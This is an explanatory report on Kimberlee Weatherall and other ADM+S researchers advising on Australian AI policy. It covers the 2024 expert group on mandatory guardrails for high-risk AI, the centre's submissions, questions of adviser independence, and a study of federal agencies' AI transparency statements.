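# Kimberlee Weatherall and ADM+S researchers as advisers on Australian AI policy

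## Weatherall, her research centre and the government's need for AI advice

Kimberlee Weatherall is a professor of law at the University of Sydney who studies how the law deals with new technology. She is also a chief investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a senior role that involves leading part of the centre's work. The centre studies automated decision-making (ADM), the use of computer systems, with or without AI, to make decisions or help people make them. In early 2024 the Australian government appointed Weatherall and 11 others to a temporary expert group on mandatory rules, which it called guardrails, for high-risk AI. Other researchers from the centre have advised through written submissions, briefings and committee seats. By the end of 2025 the government intended to rely on existing law instead of new risk-based rules, according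 to ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025*.

### From copyright to automated government

Weatherall came to AI from intellectual property law. Before she joined Sydney Law School in 2012, she worked at the Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia and at the universities of Melbourne and Queensland. An early biography from TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications association, lists her interests as digital copyright, international trade and the enforcement of intellectual property rights. With Rebecca Giblin she edited *What if we could Reimagine Copyright* (2017), a collection of essays on what copyright might look like if lawmakers designed it from scratch. She already had experience advising government. *Kimberlee Weatherall* (2019), a profile from the Berlin arts centre HKW, lists her seats on the government's advisory council on intellectual property and on the advisory committee for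 a law reform inquiry into digital copyright, as well as her regular evidence to parliamentary committees.

Her later research is about who may collect, own, link and use data about people, and how privacy law applies. This is closely related to copyright, since both bodies of law determine who may use information and on what terms. Her ADM+S profile, *Kimberlee Weatherall*, also lists a fellowship at the Gradient Institute, which researches ethical AI.

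The New South Wales Ombudsman, who handles complaints about public bodies in the state, wanted to know where state agencies and local councils used ADM. Weatherall worked on the resulting report with colleagues including Jenny Van Der Arend and Scarlet Wilcock. According to APO's *Kimberlee Weatherall*, her page in an online library of policy research, the report starts from the claim that the public has limited visibility of when and how such systems support or replace the work of public servants. ADM+S says the report includes more than 270 systems. A census of this kind is useful because people cannot contest an automated decision, or check that it was lawful, without knowing that software helped to produce it.

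Knowing which systems exist also makes it possible to test proposed laws. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?* (2025), Bello y Villarino, Weatherall, Carney and colleagues tested emerging AI frameworks against systems that public bodies use. Setting the scope of such laws is difficult. A law that applies only to AI can miss simple software that does serious harm. Robodebt, the federal scheme that wrongly raised debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, worked by averaging their annual income, which requires no AI. But a law that covers every automated system also applies to many harmless ones, and agencies then spend their effort on paperwork.

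Weatherall has also asked how much detail parliament should write itself. The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves standards bodies to fill in the technical detail. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. In a working paper on standards and assurance, Weatherall examined whether Australia should want this arrangement. She returned to the question with Fraser, Parker and colleagues in *Should Australia Follow Europe's Approach to AI Standards and Regulation?* (2025). Supporters of standards usually point to speed and to easier trade with countries that use the same ones. Critics commonly object that a technical committee ends up deciding how much unfairness or danger is acceptable, which is a political decision.

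### Who answers for harm along a supply chain

Weatherall's work with Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology and an associate investigator at ADM+S, concerns responsibility for AI systems. A company that uses AI rarely builds all of it. One firm might train a general model, another build a recruitment tool on top of it, and an employer buy the tool for its recruiters, who rely on its rankings. Suppose the tool marks down applicants with a disability. The model's developer may know its weaknesses but not that it is used for hiring, while the employer knows how it is used but cannot see inside it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that because no single party has a complete picture of the system, a law that puts the whole burden on one of them makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

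It is unclear how well existing law copes with this. Victims can already sue, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harms as hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Someone who sues in negligence has to show that the defendant could foresee the harm, failed to take reasonable care and caused the damage. Each firm in a chain can blame another on all three points. Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, offer a systems theory of foreseeability, care and causation to address this problem.

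There is some disagreement about how far existing law can address AI harms. Fraser, in *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, wants lawyers to look for ways to address them in the statutes and doctrines Australia already has, at least until better regulation arrives. He concedes that, ideally, individuals would not have to bear the cost and stress of litigation to make technology companies behave. *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems* is less hopeful about existing product liability law. It argues that Australian consumer law needs significant reform, including a clearer rule on whether AI-related services count as a "component" of goods and a new definition of "manufacturer" that fits the parties who develop and deploy AI.

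Government can rely on injured people to sue, or it can require firms to test and document their systems. Lawsuits fit the facts of each case and need no new regulator, but they depend on an injured person who can work out what happened and afford to sue. Testing and documentation duties apply before anyone gets hurt, but they impose costs on careful firms as well as careless ones. The guardrails were to be preventive duties of this kind. ADM+S lists Weatherall and Fraser's supply-chain analysis among its work for 2025. The expert group's term had ended by then, so the analysis is an unlikely source for the group's advice. Weatherall's earlier research on data, privacy and government systems is a better guide to the knowledge she brought to the group.

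### The Regulatory Project and the centre around it

Most of this research belongs to the Regulatory Project, one of the centre's main projects. Weatherall works on it with Fraser and about 20 others, including the law professors Christine Parker, Jake Goldenfein and Nicolas Suzor. They study how automation affects legal ideas such as procedural fairness (the duty to give people a fair hearing) and whether new forms of AI regulation work in practice. In 2025 the team reviewed the statements that federal agencies publish about their own use of AI, and interviewed Victorian public servants about how they buy it. Another stated purpose of the project is to serve as a hub for the centre's dealings with government, so its researchers are expected to help make regulation as well as study it.

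Weatherall also co-directs the University of Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust and Governance, which she launched in 2025. Platform.coop's *Kimberlee Weatherall* describes it as multi-disciplinary. ADM+S presents the centre as a way of embedding its own research program at the university, so support for a policy from both centres should not count as two independent opinions.

ADM+S began work on 28 August 2020 for a seven-year term ending in 2027. Its main funder is the Australian Research Council (ARC), the federal agency that awards grants for university research. In 2025 the ARC supplied A$5.5 million of the centre's A$7.3 million income. Universities added A$1.2 million in cash and partner organisations A$640,000. The centre spent most of its money on salaries. It has about 230 members across eight universities: RMIT, Queensland University of Technology, Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland,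 Sydney and New South Wales.

The centre's 20 partner organisations include Google Australia, the telecommunications company Telstra, the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network, the Consumer Policy Research Centre, the Australian Red Cross and the national broadcaster, the ABC. The centre also names the Australian Government as a key collaborator.

This mix raises a fair question about independence, because the centre advises on rules that could bind one of its partners and takes most of its money from the government it advises. Concern about company influence is eased a little by the accounts, which show that all the partners together supplied under 9 per cent of income in 2025. But companies can offer more than cash, and Telstra funds a large part of the centre's work on internet access in remote Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. The ARC grant supports a long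 research program, which leaves researchers freer than a consultant on contract to a department. It also matters that the partners include consumer groups as well as Google. Whether a particular piece of advice was independent still depends on what the researchers wrote and whose interests it served.

The centre explicitly aims to advise government, and its strategic objectives include informing policy debate. It measures its impact on that debate against annual targets for how often policy papers use its research, how many submissions it makes to major inquiries and how many seats its members hold on government and industry advisory committees.

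| Measure | 2025 target | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in policy papers | 30 | 31 |
| Submissions to major inquiries | 10 | 10 |
| Memberships of advisory committees | 25 | 32 |
| Briefings and forums for government, industry and community | 40 | 50 |

These figures count activity, so a submission counts towards the target when the centre sends it, whether or not the government acts on it. The centre reports citations, submissions and committee seats under the heading of benefits, outcomes and impact, but in its own diagram of how research takes effect, it classes policy briefs as outputs and improved policy and practice as the outcome. The figures also cover far more than AI policy. The committees include ones on food standards, sexual health and rental housing, and more than two dozen of the centre's listed policy documents cite the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, a survey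 of who can get online and afford it.

### Seats, submissions and briefings

An Australian academic who wants to advise government has roughly three ways in, and they leave very different traces.

An appointed seat on an advisory group gives the closest access to government. Members meet officials repeatedly, often while options are still in draft, and can change a proposal before the public sees it. The government picks the members, sets their questions and decides when the group ends. Members usually accept confidentiality in return for this access. The public typically gets a list of names, some terms of reference and perhaps a short note of each meeting, so it is very hard to trace any part of a policy to one member.

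Anyone can write a submission, which is a written response to a consultation or parliamentary inquiry, but nobody in government has to reply. The department or committee usually publishes it under the author's name, so readers can compare it with the later policy. Similarities don't prove that the submission influenced the policy, because dozens of other people may have asked for the same thing.

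In an invited briefing, an agency asks a researcher to explain a subject, perhaps for an hour. On 5 May 2025 Weatherall discussed approaches to AI governance with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and two days later she briefed tax office staff on the same subject. The public evidence for both meetings is an ADM+S list that gives the date and a one-line description of each. The content of a briefing stays private unless a participant publishes it or someone obtains papers under freedom of information law, which lets federal agencies withhold deliberative material when releasing it would be against the public interest. Parliamentary committees also invite witnesses to give spoken evidence, but parliament normally publishes the transcript.

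The trouble for anyone trying to measure influence is that the submission, which has the best paper trail, offers the least access.

### The 2023 consultation and the interim response

Australia had produced a good deal of AI policy before 2023, but no binding general law on AI. The Global Legal Post lists a 2019 AI Ethics Framework, a 2020 roadmap for technical standards and a 2021 report by the Australian Human Rights Commission. Generative AI then spread quickly, and in June 2023 the government opened a consultation called Safe and Responsible AI in Australia. Its discussion paper covered the technology's opportunities and its risks, such as deepfakes and misinformation. The government received more than 500 submissions, according to a news report that the Gradient Institute republished.

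In its interim response, published in January 2024, the government concluded that voluntary commitments from companies were insufficient where AI could do serious harm. It proposed to concentrate on high-risk settings and leave ordinary uses largely alone. iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* lists the possible guardrails as safety testing, transparency about the use of AI, and accountability, which might include training for developers and deployers and some form of certification. These could take effect through changes to existing law or through a new act. In the meantime, the government would create a voluntary safety standard and encourage voluntary labelling of AI-generated material. It also promised an expert advisory group to help develop the mandatory options.

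The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *AI regulation down under*, placed the government's approach between the EU's centralised, prescriptive one and Britain's looser one, which leaves each sector to its own regulator. Kate Pounder, chief executive of the Tech Council, an industry body, welcomed the clarity. David Coleman, the opposition's communications spokesman, called the response "a vanilla booklet" and complained that it contained no timetable. He had a point about the timing. The government had also committed itself to considering mandatory rules before it had settled which uses of AI were high-risk, what the rules would require of developers as against businesses that merely used the systems, or which statute would contain them. Within weeks Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, had named the 12 people who would advise on the guardrails.

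## The temporary AI Expert Group and the guardrails it advised on

Husic announced the group on 14 February 2024, 12 days after its first meeting. Its job until 30 June was to advise the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which leads federal AI policy. In *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), Husic asked for advice on transparency, testing and accountability, including options for guardrails where the risk was high. The Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) quotes the terms of reference, which limited the group to "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails".

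In a brief for a Senate hearing the day after the announcement, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) narrowed the task further to legitimate uses of AI, such as healthcare, that do good but could also cause systemic harm. It expected the first results in May.

### Twelve members, four with ties to ADM+S

Weatherall joined the group with another of the centre's chief investigators, Nicolas Suzor of Queensland University of Technology, an expert on the governance of digital technologies. Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne, founding co-director of the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, had a looser tie as an ADM+S affiliate. Bill Simpson-Young ran the Gradient Institute, one of the centre's collaborating organisations. *ADM+S researchers appointed to new Federal Government artificial intelligence expert group* (Nickels, 2024) lists all four ties. The four made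 up a third of the group, but calling them an ADM+S bloc would overstate their connection, since Simpson-Young led a separate institute and Husic's announcement mentions ADM+S only beside the names of Weatherall and Suzor.

The other eight were Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency, CSIRO; Aurélie Jacquet, chair of the national AI standards committee; Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (the rights of First Nations people in their heritage); Angus Lang, a barrister who works on intellectual property and AI; the AI researchers Simon Lucey and Toby Walsh; Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute; and Peta Wyeth, who studies how people interact with computers. Husic's list includes nobody from a large technology company, a trade union or a consumer group, so those groups had to put their views to the department through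 consultation.

The opposition criticised the group's short term rather than its members. Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024) quotes Paul Fletcher, the opposition's spokesman on the digital economy, who called the members "esteemed" but asked how anyone could expect serious advice from a body due to close on 30 June. David Coleman wanted "outcomes, not process". Fletcher had a point, because five months was long enough to compare foreign laws and sketch some options but left the group no time to hear the public's response or help draft a bill. When the options appeared in September, Fletcher and Coleman (2024) complained in *Labor continues its go slow approach to AI* that seven months had produced "yet another discussion paper".

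### Term, meetings and disclosure

The department does not appear to have announced an extension. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Ministerial Submissions from DISR Science and Technology Group* (2024) logs the advice that one part of the department sent Husic in June. It lists a submission on 3 June about the selection process for the permanent AI Advisory Body, which was to take over the group's role, and another on 25 June on the same subject "with amended timeframe". Five days before the group was due to end, its successor was apparently delayed, so an extension would have been useful. No visible item mentions one, though the department redacted the subjects of two items. ADM+S still called Weatherall a member in September, which could mean that she was still serving or just that nobody had updated the wording. The government later abandoned the permanent body, as Startup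 Daily (2025) reported.

Very little is public about how the group worked. The department gave the date of the first meeting but appears to have published no minutes and no details of pay, confidentiality terms or declared interests, though it may well hold such records. Outside experts who commented on the September paper disclosed more. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of comments for journalists, prints a conflict-of-interest statement under each comment. Aaron Snoswell, an ADM+S associate investigator who was not in the group, disclosed grant funding from OpenAI there.

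### How the proposals paper defined high risk

On 5 September 2024 the government released its proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), and gave the public four weeks to respond. The department argued that existing laws mostly apply after harm has happened, and mostly to businesses that use AI rather than those that build it. An AI system can harm many people before a court or regulator acts. The proposed guardrails would therefore apply from development onwards, but only to high-risk AI.

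A company would judge whether its system was high-risk by looking at the uses it intended or could foresee. Five of the department's six principles name a kind of harm:

- (a) harm to a person's human rights
- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety
- (c) adverse legal effects, defamation or effects of similar weight
- (d) harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups
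- (e) harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

Principle (f) covers the severity and extent of those harms, including how many people a system could affect, how likely the harm is, whether some groups would bear more of it, and how well any precautions work. Counting precautions at this stage is awkward because a company could cite its own safety measures to argue that its system is not high-risk, and so avoid the legal duty to have them.

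The European Union and Canada had both chosen to list high-risk uses, which in the EU's case included exam marking and credit scoring. With a list, a company can check whether its use counts as high-risk, but the list can include harmless tools and miss new ones. Principles adapt better, but they leave the company to judge its own risk, and it has an interest in rating that risk too low. The department preferred principles but asked for views on both approaches, and on whether Australia should ban some uses. It planned to treat defence and national security separately.

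The recruitment tool that marks down applicants with a disability shows how the principles would work. Disability discrimination affects human rights under (a) and harms a group under (d), and losing access to work is a significant effect under (c). Whether the tool harms society at large depends on how widely employers use it. Scale also matters under (f), because someone rejected by one small firm can apply elsewhere, but a tool shared by many large employers may reject the same person repeatedly.

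In a similar example of its own, the department said it would treat an automated CV scanner that determines whether someone is suitable for a job as high-risk, but probably not software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records. A tool that only ranks candidates for a human recruiter falls between the two. The recruiter formally decides, but if they read only the top 20 applications, the software has in effect rejected everyone else. The EU's list settles the matter because it includes systems that filter job applications. Under the Australian principles, the employer and its supplier would have had to decide for themselves whether the tool was high-risk.

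### General-purpose models

This test suits a general-purpose model poorly, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with it. The department's definition, adapted from Canada's draft law, is a model that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes. The proposals paper first describes the category as covering only advanced, highly capable models, but 11 pages later the department proposes to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. The difference is large, because the definition also includes small and weak models.

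A threshold of computing power could narrow it, and the department asked about 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ "FLOPS". The glossary defines that term as a computer's speed, although thresholds of this kind normally count the total operations used in training. The EU has basic duties for every general-purpose model and extra ones for those that pose systemic risk. In comments on Scimex, Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland psychologist whose research the department cited, recommended looking at the EU's approach. He also objected that a four-week consultation favoured well-funded technology companies over civil society.

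### The ten guardrails

The department divided the duties between developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI, and deployers, who supply or use it to provide a product or service. It wanted each duty to fall on whoever had the information and control to deal with the risk.

| Guardrail | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish governance policies, staff roles and a compliance strategy | Publish who oversees the system in use |
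| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks, including those inherent in a general-purpose model | Follow the developer's instructions and manage the risks of the particular use |
| 3. Data governance | Check the quality and origin of training and test data, and keep it secure | Do the same for any data they add |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test performance before release, then refine the system using feedback | Watch for new risks |
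| 5. Human oversight | Build the system so that people can understand it and step in | Train the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing people | Make AI-generated content possible to label, where feasible | Tell people when AI helps decide about them or is talking to them, and label its content |
| 7. Challenge | None listed | Give affected people a way to complain |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explain the system's abilities, risks and limits to deployers | Report incidents and new risks to developers |
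| 9. Records | Document data, design, training and testing | Document how they use the system |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show compliance before deployment | Possibly repeat the assessment after retraining or major changes |

Some duties would apply only to general-purpose models. Their developers would have to attack their own models in tests to find dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model that might develop such capabilities would have to tell the Australian government.

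Guardrail 10 matters a lot because it provides the check on compliance with the other nine. The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a regulator would do the checking. Self-assessment is cheap, but it lets companies judge their own compliance. Independent assessment needs qualified assessors, and the department acknowledged that a shortage of them might require different arrangements at first. It also expected record keeping to burden small businesses and suggested they might file simpler documents.

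In the hiring example, three companies would have duties. The firm that trained the underlying model is a developer of general-purpose AI, so under the broad proposal the guardrails would apply to it even if it had never considered recruitment. The firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool is also a developer, because it adapted the model. Before selling the tool, it would have to check whether its data, perhaps a record of past hiring, under-represents people with disabilities, and compare the tool's performance across groups. It would need to know the model's limits to do this, and guardrail 8 would require the first firm to explain them.

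The employer, as the deployer, would have to tell applicants that software helped to assess them, train recruiters to question the rankings and give rejected applicants a way to complain. It would have to report any pattern in the complaints to the tool's developer, which would have to use that feedback to improve the tool. This would help applicants who might otherwise never learn that software was involved. But guardrail 7 gives them no right to compensation, which would still have to come from existing law.

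In practice, a developer can't easily test for disability bias when many applicants choose not to disclose a disability. Carolyn Semmler, who leads a cognition research group at the University of Adelaide, warned on Scimex that some risks appear only when people use a model to make decisions, and that its performance alone does not predict them. One such risk is that a recruiter trusts a ranking too much. An employer that retrained the tool on its own staff records might also become a developer, and the department asked how much adaptation it should allow before an employer counted as one.

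### Three ways to make them law

The first option was to amend existing laws sector by sector. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and the government could learn as it went. The department expected reform to be slow and uneven, because each regulator has its own powers and priorities and some might not address AI.

The second option, a framework law, would put the definitions and guardrails in one act. They would not bind anyone until parliament amended other laws to refer to them, and existing regulators would then enforce them. Companies would face the same definitions under each of those laws, but the current limits on regulators' powers would remain.

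The third option was an Australian AI Act with enforceable duties and an independent regulator, either new or an existing one with a wider role. The Act could bind developers directly, but it would take money and time to set up and could duplicate companies' existing duties. To limit the overlap, the department suggested letting a sector's own law prevail where that law met the new standard, and pointed to Canada's plan to exempt medical devices.

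The choice matters to the rejected job applicant. If employment and discrimination laws apply to the employer but not to the firm that built the tool, the first two options might leave that firm with no enforceable duty to test it. An AI Act could require testing before the tool went on sale. The department did not name a preferred option, but in its analysis only the AI Act offered both full coverage and consistent enforcement.

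### Who wrote what

ADM+S described the group as having a larger role in developing the guardrails than the government did. *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), an ADM+S article, says the group "led the development of this proposal", although it opens by crediting the department, "assisted by" the group. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that it had developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group, and the government's press release said only that the group's work "informed" the paper. None of these accounts is impartial, since ADM+S measures its own policy impact and departments like to present policy as their own. The centre's wording has some precedent, since Husic had praised the members' ability to "steer the formation" of the guardrails in February.

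The most useful evidence is a June 2024 submission to a separate inquiry, made while the group was still within its planned term. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Online Safety Act Review* (2024) lists what the group was considering: how to define high risk, which guardrails to require, and which legal route to take, up to and including an AI Act. The main proposals in the September paper covered these same questions, so the group had an opportunity to influence all of them.

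It is harder to show that any of the content originated with the group. The same submission gives nine examples of guardrails, which the department says it based on approaches overseas. They cover eight of the final ten, leaving out data governance and supply-chain transparency. This omission does not show that the group added those two, because the list was only of examples and the department traced both guardrails to requirements in the EU's AI Act. The emphasis on testing, transparency and accountability came from the January response, which predates the group.

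The text on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property is more likely to reflect a member's influence. Janke is an authority on the subject, and the department presented it as a local need and mentioned it in the same passage as the group's range of skills. But the department did not say she proposed any of the text, and it had also heard from First Nations people and others in earlier consultations.

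The proposals paper attributes only one view to the group, that AI differs enough from other software to need a specific regulatory response. Submissions to the 2023 consultation had pointed the same way. The department listed the group's advice as one of several sources, alongside those consultations, continuing talks with industry, academics and the community, and work across government. The department was still writing after the group was due to end, because the paper describes a policy on government use of AI released on 15 August. Unless the department extended the group without announcing it, officials finished the paper without the group. The evidence fits a paper written "in consultation with" the group much better than one the group "led".

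No public record appears to show what any individual member contributed. None of these documents credits Weatherall, Suzor, Paterson or Simpson-Young with a guardrail or principle, or records that any of them disagreed with one. In a comment on the release, which ADM+S published, Weatherall said she was "really pleased to see this paper out now for discussion" and welcomed the government's recognition that Australia must ensure responsible use of AI to get the most from it. She did not claim any part of the text or say which legal option she preferred. ADM+S set out its own positions on the paper in a submission the following month.

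## Submissions and other advisory seats held by the centre's researchers

The October response was one of at least four submissions on AI that the centre made between August 2023 and October 2024. Weatherall is listed as leader of the other three. Colleagues contributed material from their own research, and she consolidated it into one document. The largest, in August 2023, had 27 contributing authors besides her.

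All three carry a disclaimer, in almost the same words, that not every contributing author or member of the centre necessarily agrees with every recommendation. A long author list is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Readers can't tell who disagreed or about what, and officials can't treat a point about consumer law as the view of 28 experts. The advantage of having many contributors is that one submission could cover legal liability, digital exclusion and the environmental impact of AI.

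### The case for acting before harm

In *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) offered "qualified support" for a risk-based approach, which places stricter requirements on firms whose systems could do more harm. They favoured it because it addresses harm during design, before any court case, and requires developers to keep monitoring a system after release.

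Their main reservation was about enforcement. If the law tells a firm to reduce a risk, they wrote, there must be "some kind of 'or what'?", meaning a real prospect of liability if it does nothing. They thought Australia was short of both the laws and the means to enforce them. Some AI harms had no legal remedy in Australia, unlike in similar countries, and many complaints went to mediation or to underfunded, overworked regulators. The submission proposed giving unions and advocacy groups more ways to enforce the law, and reconsidering who should have to prove what when several firms had built a system together.

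The discussion paper sorted AI into three levels of risk, and Weatherall and colleagues worried about harms that look brief or reversible. An agency can restore a welfare payment it stopped by mistake, but by then the recipient may have missed the rent and become homeless.

They also asked who would sort systems by risk, since the company that knows a system best has a reason to play down its risks. They suggested making firms publish some risk assessments, or giving each kind of system a default category and letting a firm show that its own product was safer. A year later, the proposals paper still left the first judgement to companies.

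The government did end up agreeing with the submission on another point. Weatherall and colleagues complained that the discussion paper's list of requirements left out data quality, and data governance became the third guardrail. But the department traced that guardrail to the EU's AI Act, so the submission may have made no difference. Their warning about human oversight is harder to turn into a rule. They thought putting a person in charge of checking a system could sometimes add to its problems or hide them.

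Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) wrote the centre's next submission, *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, dated 17 May. By then companies were building AI into phones, search engines and social media, so people were using it without having chosen to. Weatherall and colleagues asked for a public debate about the limits on three uses in particular: mass surveillance through facial recognition, scoring people by linking data from unrelated parts of their lives, and technology that infers or influences people's emotions and intentions.

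The submission also gave examples of gaps in the law, which its predecessor had covered at greater length. Australia's consumer guarantees, which entitle buyers to products of acceptable quality, would probably cover the company that sells an AI app but not the one that trained the model inside it. Overseas regulators had often relied on consumer and privacy rights that Australians did not have. Weatherall and colleagues also argued that AI can do harm too fast and too widely for individual court cases to be enough. They wanted duties that apply before release and collective remedies such as class actions.

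### The response to the proposals paper

Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) wrote the centre's response to the proposals paper. They supported the guardrails as an important step the government could take immediately, though not a complete answer to the risks of AI. Most of the changes they suggested concerned how the rules would work.

| Issue | The department's proposal | The centre's response |
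|---|---|---|
| Existing law | It mostly applies after harm has happened | Agreed |
| High-risk uses | Define them by principles, with a list as the alternative | Make the definition easy to update through binding rules |
| General-purpose models | Apply the guardrails to all of them | Decide which ones are high-risk, and keep that decision up to date |
| The guardrails | Ten duties for developers and deployers | Supported, with a case for stricter duties on government and exemptions for some heavily regulated sectors |
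| Legal route | Three options, with no stated preference | An AI Act |
| Oversight | An independent regulator, under the AI Act option | A central AI body, which might not be permanent |

An AI Act was chosen over sector-by-sector amendments and a framework law. The published summary does not reject any of the ten guardrails.

The most distinctive request from Angus and colleagues was for an act that left the details to "disallowable instruments", rules that a minister or agency makes and either house of parliament can veto. The government could then add a dangerous new use to the high-risk category without passing another act. The drawback is that parliament hands over much of the decision about which uses are dangerous, although the veto reduces this problem. A company might also build a product under one definition and sell it under another, and the veto does little to prevent that.

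They also thought that stricter rules for government could take full effect immediately. This was practical because a government can bind its own agencies without waiting for industry to prepare.

### Adviser and submitter

Of the submissions, the response to the proposals paper would create the most direct conflict between an adviser's two roles, because it assessed a text that four people with ties to the centre had advised on. APO's catalogue lists 13 authors for the response, and none of the four is among them. Weatherall may still have helped with it, but the listing does not indicate that she led it.

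The overlap is clearer in the submissions she did lead. In May 2024 the expert group was still within its planned term, so she was advising the department on options for mandatory guardrails while publicly arguing to the Senate for such duties. On 25 October, she led a submission to parliament's public accounts committee, which was examining government use of AI. In that submission, *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024) backed mandatory guardrails across the economy and a body with the power to impose them on federal agencies. Both submissions identify her as the leader in their opening notes on authorship, and neither mentions the expert group.

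The omission matters because a committee weighs evidence partly by who gives it. A senator might reasonably want to know that a witness who favours new rules is also helping the department design them. Members of an advisory group may also learn which way officials are leaning, which gives them an advantage over other submitters. The department could also count the same view twice if it takes support from an adviser's own research centre as outside approval of the plan.

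There is still a good case for allowing both roles. Australia has few specialists in AI law, and a rule that kept advisers out of public inquiries would deprive parliament of evidence from some of the best informed. Husic had announced Weatherall's appointment publicly. Because the group's advice is not public, her submissions are among the few places where the public can read what a member thought about regulation. Her position had also changed little. The August 2023 submission had recommended duties that apply before release six months before she joined the group, so it is hard to argue that the seat gave her those views. The two roles were compatible, but a sentence disclosing her membership would have let the committees judge that for themselves.

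### Copyright, the courts and open government

The Attorney-General's Department convenes the Copyright and AI Reference Group to consider how copyright law should deal with AI. Its members include Weatherall and Kylie Pappalardo of Queensland University of Technology, an associate investigator at the centre. When the group issued a consultation paper, Weatherall and five co-authors sent in a submission, according to ADM+S. She was therefore responding to a consultation by a group she belonged to. The annual report does not describe what advice either of them gave the group.

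The Victorian Law Reform Commission, which recommends changes to Victorian law, drew more heavily on the centre for its inquiry into the use of AI in courts. In March 2025 it asked five people from the centre for their opinion of New South Wales guidelines on generative AI, particularly on when courts should restrict its use or make people disclose it. The commission later appointed six people from the centre to its expert group: Weatherall, Christine Parker, Jake Goldenfein, Julian Thomas, Aaron Snoswell and Will Cesta, a doctoral student. Four of the six are chief investigators. The appointments gave the centre plenty of access, but they also made several of the commission's experts close colleagues, whose agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. ADM+S reports the appointments but does not attribute any of the commission's recommendations to them.

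Other members advise on AI in narrower fields. Flora Salim, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, sits on a technical panel for the Australian Defence AI Research Network. Thomas has advised the federal education department on what AI research infrastructure Australia needs.

In May 2026, ADM+S announced that Weatherall had become one of six civil society members of Australia's Open Government Forum, which also has six government representatives. The forum is helping to shape a national action plan that covers AI, public ethics, safety and digital services. An Australian Government directory lists an appointment for her from 8 May 2026 to 31 December 2028, which is consistent with this seat. The seat should give her a say in how open government is about AI, but the forum covers a much wider subject than the expert group did.

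The body closest to the government's own AI decisions has no members from outside government. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026), which sets federal policy on government technology, announced the AI Review Committee in June. The committee will give agencies non-binding advice on high-risk or unusual uses of AI before they begin, and on serious incidents afterwards. The six officials on it include the Privacy Commissioner and the head of the AI Safety Institute, the unit inside the industry department that tests AI systems.

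The centre's researchers also briefed government bodies, including the Productivity Commission. Besides her meetings with the competition regulator and the tax office, Weatherall discussed AI governance with the Australian Defence Force and Microsoft Australia in 2025. She spoke about generative AI to a forum of digital platform regulators and met both the New South Wales Privacy Commissioner and the Australian Information Commissioner. She and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, a colleague at Sydney, also met the New South Wales Department of Customer Service about its framework for assessing AI.

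### Checking the government's own transparency

In the October 2024 submission to the public accounts committee, Weatherall and colleagues warned that the federal government was at high risk of failing in its aim to set an example in the use of AI. They said its rules for itself were weaker than the voluntary ones it had written for business. They also found many systems in New South Wales that could already run without human involvement. Without buying or changing anything, an agency could stop having staff check the results, and the public and senior officials might not notice.

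They doubted that a new federal policy would make agencies accountable enough. The policy required most federal departments and agencies to name an official responsible for AI and, by February 2025, to publish a statement explaining how they used it. Six months after that deadline, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair examined whether the statements existed, whether ordinary people could find them and whether they contained useful information (*AI Transparency in Practice*, 2026).

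The researchers searched in two stages. First, they imitated a member of the public with some technical skill, using code to run repeated Google searches of government websites, and eventually found 110 links. They then took a list of public bodies from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information, and matched 198 of them to websites. They searched each site automatically and by hand and found 101 links. They trusted the second search more because it left out courts and parliamentary bodies that the policy does not cover. Very few agencies had followed the DTA's recommendation to put the link in a site-wide menu.

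The researchers published early results in October 2025. In Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency*, they complained that the policy "seems to be ignored by many agencies". The DTA then contacted them and shared its list of 92 bodies it considered bound by the policy, all of which it believed had complied.

Comparing the lists revealed mistakes in both. The researchers had missed the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet because it was not on the list they had started from. The DTA had counted a statement from the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which closed in 2014. With the additions, the researchers had 110 statements to read. They now concluded that many of the agencies bound by the policy had published a statement, though very likely not all, a much milder conclusion than that many had ignored the policy.

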